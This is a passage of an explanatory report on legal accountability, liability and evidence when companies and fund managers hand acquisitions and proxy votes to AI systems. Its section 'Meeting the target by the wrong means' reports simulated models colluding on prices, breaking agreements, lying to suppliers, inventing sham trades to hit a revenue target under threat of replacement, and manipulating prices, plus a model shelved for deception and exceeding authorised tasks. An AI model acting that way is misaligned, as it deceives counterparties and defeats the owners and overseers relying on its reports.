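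Britain holds named people responsible more broadly, but only in financial firms. Its senior managers regime began in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Under the current rules, described in the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a firm needs regulatory approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function. A statement of responsibilities sets out what each senior manager answers for. Regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach in their area of responsibility.

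The regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations officer, who normally oversees technology, but thinks other senior managers could also be answerable for AI tools in their own areas. A manager in charge of insurance claims, for example, probably could not shift responsibility to the head of technology.

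The regime is becoming lighter. Most of the first changes, set out in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), took effect on 24 April 2026. The government plans legislation that would let firms make some senior appointments by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Those managers would have the same duties as before. In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people in less senior roles, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

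Senior managers' duties regarding AI are still unclear. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, what level of assurance it expects from them. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the authority's own review of AI left the regime unchanged. In November the authority reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). But the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the authority's recent findings on good practice revealed little about what it expects.

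Shareholders can't count on regulators to act after a bad acquisition, because regulators can act only if a rule was broken. If the hypothetical company were a bank, overpaying for a target would not normally break the rules, but letting software commit the bank's capital without proper controls might, even if the purchase turned out well.

### The oversight duty

Under Delaware law, directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or ignore its warnings. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that directors may be liable for such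 a breach even if the company's charter protects them from paying damages for carelessness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about hygiene, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe an oversight duty within their own areas.

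No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In June, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that there was still no known final decision. Shareholders have since sued on behalf of Apple and Alphabet in California. The complaints, described in Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* and *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, concern the material the companies used to train AI, not decisions that directors left to software.

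Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, expects the legal standard to stay the same while the evidence changes. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that a board cannot have consciously ignored a warning that its software never raised, but it could still have consciously ignored signs that the software itself was failing, such as fewer alerts while whistleblower complaints increased. His *Algorithmic Oversight* adds that officers often work closer to these systems than the board does and must pass such warnings upward.

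Suppose that after ten of the thirty small purchases, the finance team shows the board that every acquired business is earning a fifth less than the system forecast. If the directors ignored this warning and bought twenty more on the same forecasts, they would add $200 million in overpayments, but they might still win in court. In *Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, and it distinguished failing to monitor business risk from failing to stop fraud or other illegal conduct. An oversight claim over a single overpriced acquisition with no earlier warning would be even weaker.

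Even where safety is at stake, such claims often fail. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the company's board created an aerospace safety committee (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026)). In January 2024 a door plug came off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claims in August 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that, to support such a claim, a warning must clearly point to illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the harm that followed, and the directors must have consciously ignored it. Regular reports of serious risks did not by themselves show bad faith. Some claims survive, including one over sexual misconduct that the court allowed to proceed in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage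 Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026)).

### How rarely directors pay

If directors are almost never penalized for bad decisions, shareholders lose little deterrence by giving those decisions to software, which is never penalized. This objection to the accountability argument is serious because directors have several layers of protection from such penalties.

The business judgment rule defeats most claims over honest mistakes. In 1986, after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware also began letting corporate charters free directors from damages for carelessness. The directors in that case paid little of the $23.5 million settlement, because insurers contributed about $10 million and the family that had bought the company paid most of the rest. A company can also indemnify its directors, covering their legal costs and sometimes the damages. It generally cannot cover damages in a derivative suit, which a shareholder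 brings on the company's behalf, but it can buy insurance that does.

*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Settlements have since grown, but directors still rarely pay personally. An oversight suit against Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) calls it one of the largest derivative settlements ever. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to reach trial, as Yehonatan Shiman notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

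Shareholder claims over AI-related decisions are also difficult outside the United States. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which considers such claims in several common-law countries, describes litigation over the duty to act in the company's best interests as "extraordinarily rare". Shareholders have to overcome the restrictions on derivative claims, and judges then avoid second-guessing commercial choices. In Ireland and some other countries, the usual test is whether the director honestly believed that the decision served the company.

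The paper identifies two exceptions to that lenient test. One is bad faith. For example, the head of a board's technology committee could act in bad faith by hiding an audit that found problems with an AI system, after which the board votes to expand the system's use. The other exception applies when a director never considered the company's interests. Under *Charterbridge*, a British case from 1970, the court then asks whether an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have believed that the transaction would benefit the company.

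The *Charterbridge* test could apply to a director who approved a system's proposal without thinking about it, but the director could still pass. If the target looked worth $1.5 billion at the time, an honest and intelligent director might have approved the purchase too.

Shareholders may have a better claim if the company misled them about how it makes decisions. American regulators and investors have brought cases over "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI. A company could also mislead investors by understating that use. If its reports said that directors assessed every large acquisition when they only signed off on the software's choices, investors might sue over the false statement without having to show that any acquisition was a bad decision.

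Directors and executives can lose their jobs as well as their money. *CEO Turnover after Acquisitions* (Kenneth Lehn and Mengxin Zhao, 2006) studied 714 American acquisitions from the 1990s. Within five years, 47% of the buyers' chief executives had been replaced, and they were more likely to be replaced the worse the acquisition had been for shareholders. Software has no career to protect, so this supports having a human decider better than the threat of damages does. But the study doesn't show that the fear of losing their jobs makes executives buy more carefully. It also concerns chief executives, who usually propose acquisitions, more than the directors who approve them.

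### Who pays for the $300 million

The law could instead settle who pays without deciding who is to blame. Suppose the hypothetical company follows its system's recommendation and overpays by $300 million in cash, so that its shares fall from $50 to $47. Suppose also that the system makes this mistake in one purchase out of five and the other four are fairly priced.

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if nobody was at fault. If it owed its own shareholders $300 million, each would receive $3 a share, but the money would come from the company they own:

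($4.7 billion − $0.3 billion) ÷ 100 million shares = $44 a share

For each share, the shareholders now have $44 in stock and $3 in cash, the same $47 as before, and legal costs would leave them with less. If people who had since sold their shares could also claim, the remaining shareholders would pay them. Strict liability makes more sense when an automated decision harms customers or other outsiders, because the shareholders who profit from the system then pay for the harm it causes.

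Making directors pay would recover very little of shareholders' losses. If the company's six directors each owned $10 million and lost all of it, shareholders would receive $60 million, or 60 cents a share. Liability on that scale might make directors careful, or it might make sensible people refuse the job.

A supplier with enough money could repay the full $300 million. If it expected to repay such a loss on one purchase in five, it would need to add about $60 million, or 60 cents a share, to its fee for each purchase. But software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at around the fees paid. A supplier that charged $5 million might then owe the company 5 cents a share.

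The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes software manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company that overpaid for an acquisition. Defects in an acquisition system would also be hard to identify, since one failed purchase does not prove its forecast wrong.

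Compulsory insurance would spread the loss. If an insurer added 25% to the expected loss of $60 million to cover its own costs and profit, it would charge $75 million for each purchase, or 75 cents a share.

| Who pays for the overpayment | What shareholders have left per share after this purchase | Average per purchase if one in five is an overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compensates them | $47.00 | $49.40 |
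| The company, before legal costs | $47.00 | $49.40 |
| The six directors, with all they own | $47.60 | $49.52 |
| The supplier, for a higher fee | $49.40 | $49.40 |
| An insurer, for a premium | $49.25 | $49.25 |

The supplier and the insurer make the result more predictable, but on average shareholders pay for that protection themselves, and diversified investors have little use for it. The directors' payments raise the average result slightly, though directors facing such a risk would ask for higher pay.

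Liability therefore benefits these shareholders mainly if it prevents mistakes. If the prospect of paying led the supplier to halve the error rate, the extra fee would fall to $30 million and shareholders would have $49.70 a share on average, a gain of 30 cents. The supplier is best placed to correct a flaw in the model, but it is less likely to know that the target's largest customer is about to leave. A director with contacts in the industry might find that out before the company signs.

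An insurer could demand regular tests of the system and charge careless boards more. Motor insurers can set prices this way because they have records of millions of accidents. An insurer covering automated acquisitions would have few comparable cases, and the supplier could replace the model before the insurer learned how often that model overpays.

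## How well automated systems make company-wide decisions

The case for keeping people in charge depends partly on how often automated systems get major decisions wrong. Nobody has measured this for real acquisitions. Researchers have instead put AI models in charge of simulated companies, where the models set prices, order stock and raise money but do not buy other companies.

### Eleven years as finance chief

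*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as the finance chief of a simulated consumer lender over 132 months. In the test, called EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15 million in cash. Each month the model can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money by borrowing or selling shares, or do nothing. Money from a successful request arrives one to six months later, so a model that waits until cash is short may be too late. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

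Eleven models took the test in early 2026. Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived the full period, although the survival rates they list for the eleven models average about 19%. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and raised $92.4 million on average. Only two human experts took part, both finance professionals, one with more than eight years of experience and the other with more than fourteen. They survived every run and raised an average of $207.1 million, but the spread in their results implies that one raised about $110 million and the other about $304 million, so one did only a little better than the best model. Two specialists with the same lengths of experience had also checked the simulator's accounts, so the experts may have known the simulation before they played it.

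Raising more money is not necessarily better for shareholders. The final score adds the company's remaining cash to five times its annual revenue, without deducting debt or adjusting for new shares. The company began with 10.5 million shares at $10 each, and the experts sold an average of $131.1 million in new shares. If those shares had sold at the starting price, the original shareholders would have been left with about 44% of the company.

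Many of the failures came from inattention. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of cash in every run, while the experts closed the books in 94% of months. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the 16% survival rate does not show what automated systems can do now.

### Four advisers who disagree

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to a chief executive's work. In their test, CEO-BENCH, a model reads conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then moves capital between a company's divisions. Five small or older models each went once through 13 scenarios at seven invented companies. Overall scores ranged from 64 to 74. No human executives took the test, so the models' performance cannot be compared with people's.

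In one scenario, the company had been increasing funding for a fast-growing division when the division's market suddenly shrank by 35%. Qwen-Plus moved 22% of the company's capital and scored 88. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3%, on the grounds that the division still had long-term potential, and scored 35. At another company, with about eight months of cash left, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved too much. It largely adopted the marketing chief's view and moved 21%, more than the finance chief thought the company's lenders would tolerate.

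The models' most common fault was excessive caution, but this finding depends on the scoring rules, which draw on research by the consulting firm McKinsey linking bold reallocation to higher company value. A board that doubted that research would have given some of the cautious plans higher scores.

### Newer models against simple rules

Later tests compare AI models with fixed rules that involve no AI. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an unrelated test with nearly the same name, had models run a software start-up. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had them run an import and export business. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies competed in one market. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), models ran a coffee roaster that traded with farmers, retailers and a rival.

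| Test | Simulated period | Best model's result | Result of the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 500 days, starting with $1 million | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million in cash, in the best of three runs | $15.8 million |
| Pan and colleagues | A long run of trading days | Average final net worth of $188,488 | More than twice as much, for the best strategy that experts designed |
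| Yan and colleagues | 500 days | GPT-6 Astra: average gain of $116,940 | Average loss of $47,300 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | 90 days | Claude Sonnet 5.5: average net income of $15,925 | $3,163 |

The fixed rules beat every model in the first two tests. In the last two, which included newer models, the best models beat the rules. This suggests that models are improving, though the rules also varied in quality between tests. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for their rules and reported the best, so the rules were in effect tuned to the test while the models were not.

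A model's average or best result can also hide bankruptcies. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. In Yan and colleagues' later test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each avoided bankruptcy in all 24 runs. But five of the eight models in that test did worse than the fixed rules, so a company's results would depend heavily on which model it chose.

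Even the best results provide little evidence about mergers. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, a model could change a price, check the effect on sales and try again a week later, which is impossible with a merger. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an earlier simulation of the car industry in which AI beat human players on profit and market share but handled unpredictable events poorly.

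### A board of chatbots

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared six boards of human executives with one board of chatbots as each discussed the same business case (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). Human experts and AI assessors then rated each board on eight criteria, including the quality of its decision and its use of facts. According to INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board did significantly better on decision quality, evidence, participation and planning. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data, but the assessors found the chatbots weaker at building trust.

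The assessors rated the discussions and the resulting plans, but no company carried out the plans, so nobody knows which would have earned more. A board that quotes figures fluently may score well even if its decisions are poor. The study tested one AI board on one case, so the result could depend on that case. The researchers recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and test options, not to replace directors. One of them, Valery Yakubovich, told Stern that he could not see when people would be sure AI would act "without major or obvious mistakes".

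### Too few mergers to judge by

A company could try to judge a system by its record. Suppose half of all acquisitions succeed and a supplier says its system gets 60% right. The company wants to know whether the system is really better than a coin toss.

| Number of acquisitions | Chance that a coin toss gets at least 60% right | Chance that a true 60% system gets at least 60% right |
|---|---|---|
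| 5 | 50% | 68% |
| 10 | 38% | 63% |
| 50 | 10% | 56% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 53% |

Six successes in ten acquisitions would prove almost nothing. The usual statistical standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To meet it, the company would need about 194 acquisitions, which would take almost 390 years at one large acquisition every two years.

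A supplier with 100 such customers could collect data on 194 acquisitions in about four years. It would need to wait several more years to learn how the last of them turned out, and the results would describe a model that it had probably replaced long before. Success is also hard to measure. If profits rise after a merger, they might have risen anyway, and nobody can observe what the company would have earned without it.

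Testing the system on past acquisitions would be quicker, but a language model's training data may include their outcomes. Han and colleagues removed names and dates from their data for this reason. Forecasting new events avoids the problem. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* describes a tournament in which leading models were significantly better than experienced people at predicting which new technology ventures would succeed in raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The results were known within weeks. This is good evidence that models can judge business prospects, but raising money from the public is a much narrower kind of success than a profitable merger.

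### Zillow and Knight Capital

A company with plenty of data can still notice an error too late. Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 using software that forecast their resale prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the home-buying business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

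Zillow's software forecast resale prices that were too high as the market cooled, and managers used those forecasts to decide how many homes to buy. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the managers had sped up purchases to catch up with a rival, Opendoor, and had limited their pricing experts' freedom to question the software's figures. The same forecasting error on 300 homes would have cost Zillow far less. No single home mattered to shareholders, so the critical decision was the managers' decision to expand.

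Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more money in much less time. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the last. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software started an obsolete program on the eighth server. The program kept sending orders because, years earlier, Knight had moved the function that would have stopped it. Knight made four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

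The program did what its code specified, and it was not AI. Knight's staff had left it on the servers for years after they stopped using it. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no automatic control cut off trading when the firm's positions became too large. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

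Knight survived by raising $400 million from investors, who received the right to about 70% of the company. Existing shareholders lost most of their company because of a software update that no board would normally discuss. A trading limit that the software could not exceed would have helped them, but reserving mergers and share issues for directors would not have.

### The same mistake in many companies

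An investor with shares in many companies normally has some protection from one company's bad decision, but less if the companies all use the same model. Suppose an investor holds equal stakes in 20 companies like the hypothetical one. Each pays $1.5 billion in cash for a different target, with a 20% chance of overpaying by $300 million, or 6% of the buyer's value. In one case their errors are independent, and in the other a possible flaw in their shared model means that either all 20 overpay or none do.

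| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss across the 20 holdings | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Chance that at least ten companies overpay | 0.3% | 20% |
| Chance that all 20 overpay | About 1 in 95 trillion | 20% |

Real systems would fall somewhere between the two. Companies give the same model different information and instructions, which should make its errors less alike. But buying models from different suppliers may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

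An index fund that also owned shares in the sellers would recover much of an overpayment, but not the loss from a factory that the buyer closed by mistake.

Even a system that works well for one company can affect an investor's holdings in others. Yan and colleagues measured this by replacing one company's fixed rules with a model and comparing results across the market. GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own company's result by about $132,000 on average but cost the seven rivals about $221,000 combined, so an investor who owned all eight would have been worse off. With GPT-6 Astra, both the company and its rivals did better. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect on the whole market varied between runs, so the figures show that such side effects can happen but not how large they would be in a real industry. Under *McRitchie*, directors choosing between the two models should consider only their own company's result.

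### Meeting the target by the wrong means

A capable system may also pursue its goal in ways its owners would not accept. In July 2026 the AI safety company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 earned the most, but according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

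Sugiura and colleagues tested something closer to accounting fraud. They told the models running two rival coffee roasters that the board would replace them unless revenue reached $20,000 in 30 days, and that no other measure counted. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most that consumers would pay. Each could then record $30,000 of revenue without doing any real business.

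The rival made inflated trades in all three runs when it was a second copy of GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in two when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades. None of the models had traded with its rival in the main test, where they simply maximised profit, so the people who set the target bear part of the blame. But a company cannot count on forbidding every trick in advance. When the researchers set a profit target and valued leftover stock at market prices, which made the original scheme unprofitable, the two copies of GPT-6 Astra manipulated the market price instead.

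Acquisitions offer a legal way to do something similar. Suppose the hypothetical company earns $250 million a year, or $2.50 for each of its 100 million shares, and tells its system to raise earnings per share. The system buys a declining business that earns $150 million a year. It pays with 30 million new shares, worth $1.5 billion, but the business is worth only $1.2 billion:

Earnings per share: ($250 million + $150 million) ÷ 130 million ≈ $3.08

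Value per share: ($5.0 billion + $1.2 billion) ÷ 130 million ≈ $47.69

Earnings per share have risen by 23%, but each share has lost $2.31 in value. Human executives whose bonuses depend on earnings per share are also tempted to make such a purchase. An automated system could search thousands of targets for the purchase that improves the measure most, so a badly chosen measure could do more damage than it would with human executives.

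Developers sometimes find such problems before release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Exceeding its authorised tasks would be an especially serious fault in a system with authority to commit a company's money. A board that buys a model has to rely largely on the supplier's tests, since it would struggle to reproduce them.

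### How well people choose acquisitions

Human directors and executives do not set a high standard. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) measured how American buyers' share prices changed around acquisition announcements. Between 1998 and 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost 12 cents for every dollar spent, or $240 billion in total. A relatively small number of very large losses accounted for most of this.

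Share prices at the announcement of an acquisition show only what investors expected. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) compares the winners and losers of close contests between two bidders for the same company, using the losers to estimate how the winners would have done without the purchase. The two groups' shares had performed similarly before the contest, but the losers' shares did 24% better over the following three years.

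Contested purchases may be unusually expensive, because rival bidders push up the price. More recent evidence is also more favorable to buyers. *Value Creation from M&As* (Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, 2017) found that American acquisitions after 2009 created value for the buyers' shareholders on average, with the largest purchases improving most. The paper associates the change with better corporate governance after the financial crisis. If this is right, human supervision can improve, and directors' record from 1998 is as poor a guide to their present ability as EnterpriseArena's scores are to the ability of current models.

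The human record on acquisitions makes it more plausible that a good system could choose them better than many boards do, but it does not show that any existing system can. A system that learned from past acquisitions might also learn the habits that made them expensive, such as bidding more when a rival appears.

Companies can also use AI to give directors and executives better analysis while leaving the decision to them. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers worked on strategy with a specialised AI system, with the general model GPT-4o or without AI. Experienced managers produced better strategies without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers mainly became more confident. So the benefit may depend on who sits on the board, and directors' own opinions of how much the system helped would be a poor measure of it.

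### What a slower decision costs

Human review takes time, and a faster rival may buy the target first. Suppose a system proposes four sound purchases for every overpayment. A sound purchase gains shareholders $1 a share and an overpayment loses them $3. If the company buys whatever the system proposes, the average result of a proposal is:

(80% × $1) − (20% × $3) = 20 cents a share

If directors reject a third of the overpayments and none of the sound purchases, the average rises to 40 cents, and the review is worthwhile as long as the company loses less than half of its purchases to faster bidders. If the directors catch only a tenth of the overpayments, the average is 26 cents, and losing just under a quarter of the purchases cancels the benefit. How much delay shareholders should accept therefore depends on how well the directors find mistakes.

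Directors' deliberation usually accounts for little of the time a large merger takes. Microsoft's purchase of Activision took 21 months, mostly because of disputes with regulators, so another week of discussion by either board would have made little difference. In share trading, by contrast, Knight lost $460 million in less time than most boards would need to assemble. People can set limits and a cut-off for a trading system, but trades happen too fast for them to judge each one.

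Boards could have less time to decide on mergers. If several bidders have systems that can value a company in an afternoon, a seller may demand binding offers within days, and a board that needs three weeks will miss some good purchases. Directors could prepare by studying likely targets, and agreeing on the most they would pay, before any comes up for sale. They would still need time to consider what the seller's confidential accounts revealed.

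## When shareholders' own votes are decided by software

If the law requires a shareholder vote on an acquisition, shareholders can reject a bad purchase that the directors approved. But this check works only if someone on the shareholders' side assesses the deal. Most shares in large listed companies belong to people who never see the ballot, and the institutions that vote on their behalf increasingly use software to do it.

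### Who votes the shares

Suppose a teacher saves through a pension plan, which puts her money into a fund. The fund's manager, which American law calls an investment adviser, usually votes the fund's shares. Few managers attend shareholder meetings, so they send their votes in advance through a representative, or proxy.

The manager owes fiduciary duties to its clients, separate from the duties that directors owe. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, published on 2 December 2026, restates them. The duty of care requires the manager to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and to vote in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires it to disclose conflicts of interest and obtain the client's informed consent to them.

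Many fund managers came to believe they had to vote on everything. In his speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division responsible for fund managers, traced this belief to a 1988 letter in which the Labor Department treated voting a pension plan's shares as a fiduciary act. He pointed out that the SEC had never required managers to vote every time.

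The December guidance confirms that managers need not accept the power to vote. EconoTimes' *SEC Clarifies Advisers' Options for Handling Client Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that, if the client agrees, a manager can leave shares unvoted or vote "abstain". The manager can also use mirror voting, which copies the proportions in which other shareholders voted, or pass-through voting, which lets the fund's investors choose. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said a day later that managers remain responsible for their voting decisions even when they use outside advice.

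### From pre-filled ballots to AI

Because large asset managers vote at thousands of meetings a year, many hire a proxy adviser, usually ISS or Glass Lewis, to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. The manager chooses a voting policy. The adviser's platform then fills in each ballot according to that policy and submits it at the deadline unless the manager changes it.

This process can amount to delegation even without AI. If nobody at the manager would have noticed a different recommendation, the proxy adviser has decided the vote. Daly said that overriding a default takes effort, and asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise if its votes on non-routine matters nearly always match a proxy adviser's standard positions.

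In 2020 the SEC advised managers who used pre-filled ballots to consider how they would handle new information that arrived from a company before the software submitted their votes. The SEC (2022) later rescinded that guidance, but the general duties of care and loyalty still apply, whatever tool the manager uses.

AI can now do the research as well as the form-filling. Daly imagined an agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting documents, compares them with the manager's stated values and recommends how to vote, almost for free. He said that people must review the output, and that AI should enhance human judgement, not replace it. He was speaking for himself, so his remarks do not bind managers.

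### JPMorgan and Wells Fargo

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages about $4.3 trillion, told staff that it would stop using proxy advisers in the United States. It would instead rely on Proxy IQ, a new in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to a Reuters report (Saini, 2026, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*). In a Fortune commentary, *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026), Torrenzano claimed that the firm would now "rely solely" on its internal system.

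J.P. Morgan Asset Management describes a larger role for people in its own *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It says AI helps to assess filings, collect data and summarise research, while stewardship specialists and investment staff make the decisions. The lawyers Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (2026) that Proxy IQ gives portfolio managers recommendations.

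People also decide contested votes at J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Under its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), the firm considers mergers and contested board elections case by case. An employee called the proxy administrator either passes the vote to portfolio managers or decides it based on the firm's experience with similar votes.

The stewardship report describes one such decision from 2025, before the firm announced Proxy IQ. An activist investor, who campaigns for changes at companies, wanted four board seats at the energy company Phillips 66 and wanted it to separate its midstream business, which includes pipelines. JPMorgan's staff met both sides. The staff agreed that the refineries had performed poorly but doubted the case for the separation, so they voted for two of the activist's four candidates.

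Under JPMorgan's guidelines, an outside voting service may decide how to vote a company's shares if only certain index-tracking portfolios hold them. A vote on a merger could then be cast without anyone at JPMorgan considering it.

Managers want software because they vote on so many proposals. In 2025 the firm had 31 stewardship specialists and voted on 100,672 proposals, or about 13 per specialist every working day. More than 1,100 investment staff share the work, and fixed rules settle many routine votes, so a contested merger should get far more attention than this average suggests.

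Later that month, Wells Fargo (2026) announced a different change, in which its wealth-management arm would vote according to its own policy and instructions, using a "custom policy engine" from the technology company Broadridge. The announcement does not mention AI or specify who decides contested votes. Reuters could not verify a report that the bank had dropped ISS. The change excludes Wells Fargo's mutual funds, which another firm, Allspring, manages and votes (Romanek, in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors*).

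A policy engine can easily apply a rule such as voting against directors who miss too many meetings, but a rule like that can't determine whether an acquisition target is worth $1.5 billion. For a merger, someone has to give the engine a specific instruction, or the policy needs a default, such as supporting the board.

At the largest institutions, people still seem to make the important decisions. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) draws on conversations with stewardship leaders at 19 institutions and concludes that investors use AI to inform their votes, "though not to make voting decisions, yet". Those conversations took place in late 2025, before JPMorgan and Wells Fargo announced their changes. Smaller institutions may rely on ordinary chatbots because they cannot afford to build a system like JPMorgan's.

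### Four chatbots and 49 proxy fights

In a proxy fight, an activist asks shareholders to elect its own board candidates or reject a transaction. Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, tested how chatbots would have voted in 49 fights that shareholders decided between 2023 and 2025. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same prompt on three different days. Each chatbot had to act as an analyst advising investors and recommend the company's side, the activist's side or a split vote, using only information from before the meeting.

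| | Company | Activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbots, in the 49 fights | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Actual results of the 49 fights | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Most of the chatbots' apparent bias towards activists may come from the choice of fights. The proxy advisers' averages, which make the chatbots look much friendlier to activists by comparison, also cover fights outside these 49. In the 49 fights alone, according to the study, one proxy adviser backed the company in 50% of those on which it made a recommendation, and the other in 31%. The average of the two is about 40%, close to the chatbots' 37%.

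The study gives better evidence that chatbots are inconsistent. In 38% of the fights, a chatbot changed its vote at least once when the researchers repeated the question. Two managers who each ask the same chatbot once, a day apart, could therefore cast different votes. Gemini backed the company in 23% of cases and Perplexity in 41%.

The chatbots also relied heavily on the proxy advisers. They cited support from ISS or Glass Lewis in 71% of their recommendations for the company, more often than any other reason, and in 58% of their recommendations for activists. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, compared with 6% for leading business media. Estin and colleagues suggest testing whether companies and activists should "flood the zone" with more releases, which would be a cheap way to influence votes.

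The test has other weaknesses. Some answers referred to the actual result, although the chatbots had been told to ignore anything after the cut-off date. Companies won most of the fights outright, so this hindsight probably made the chatbots favour companies more. Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, notes that the chatbots had no voting policy to follow, which makes the results most relevant to small investors. She quotes the founder of an AI voting company as arguing that a tool should be judged by how faithfully it reflects an investor's own policy.

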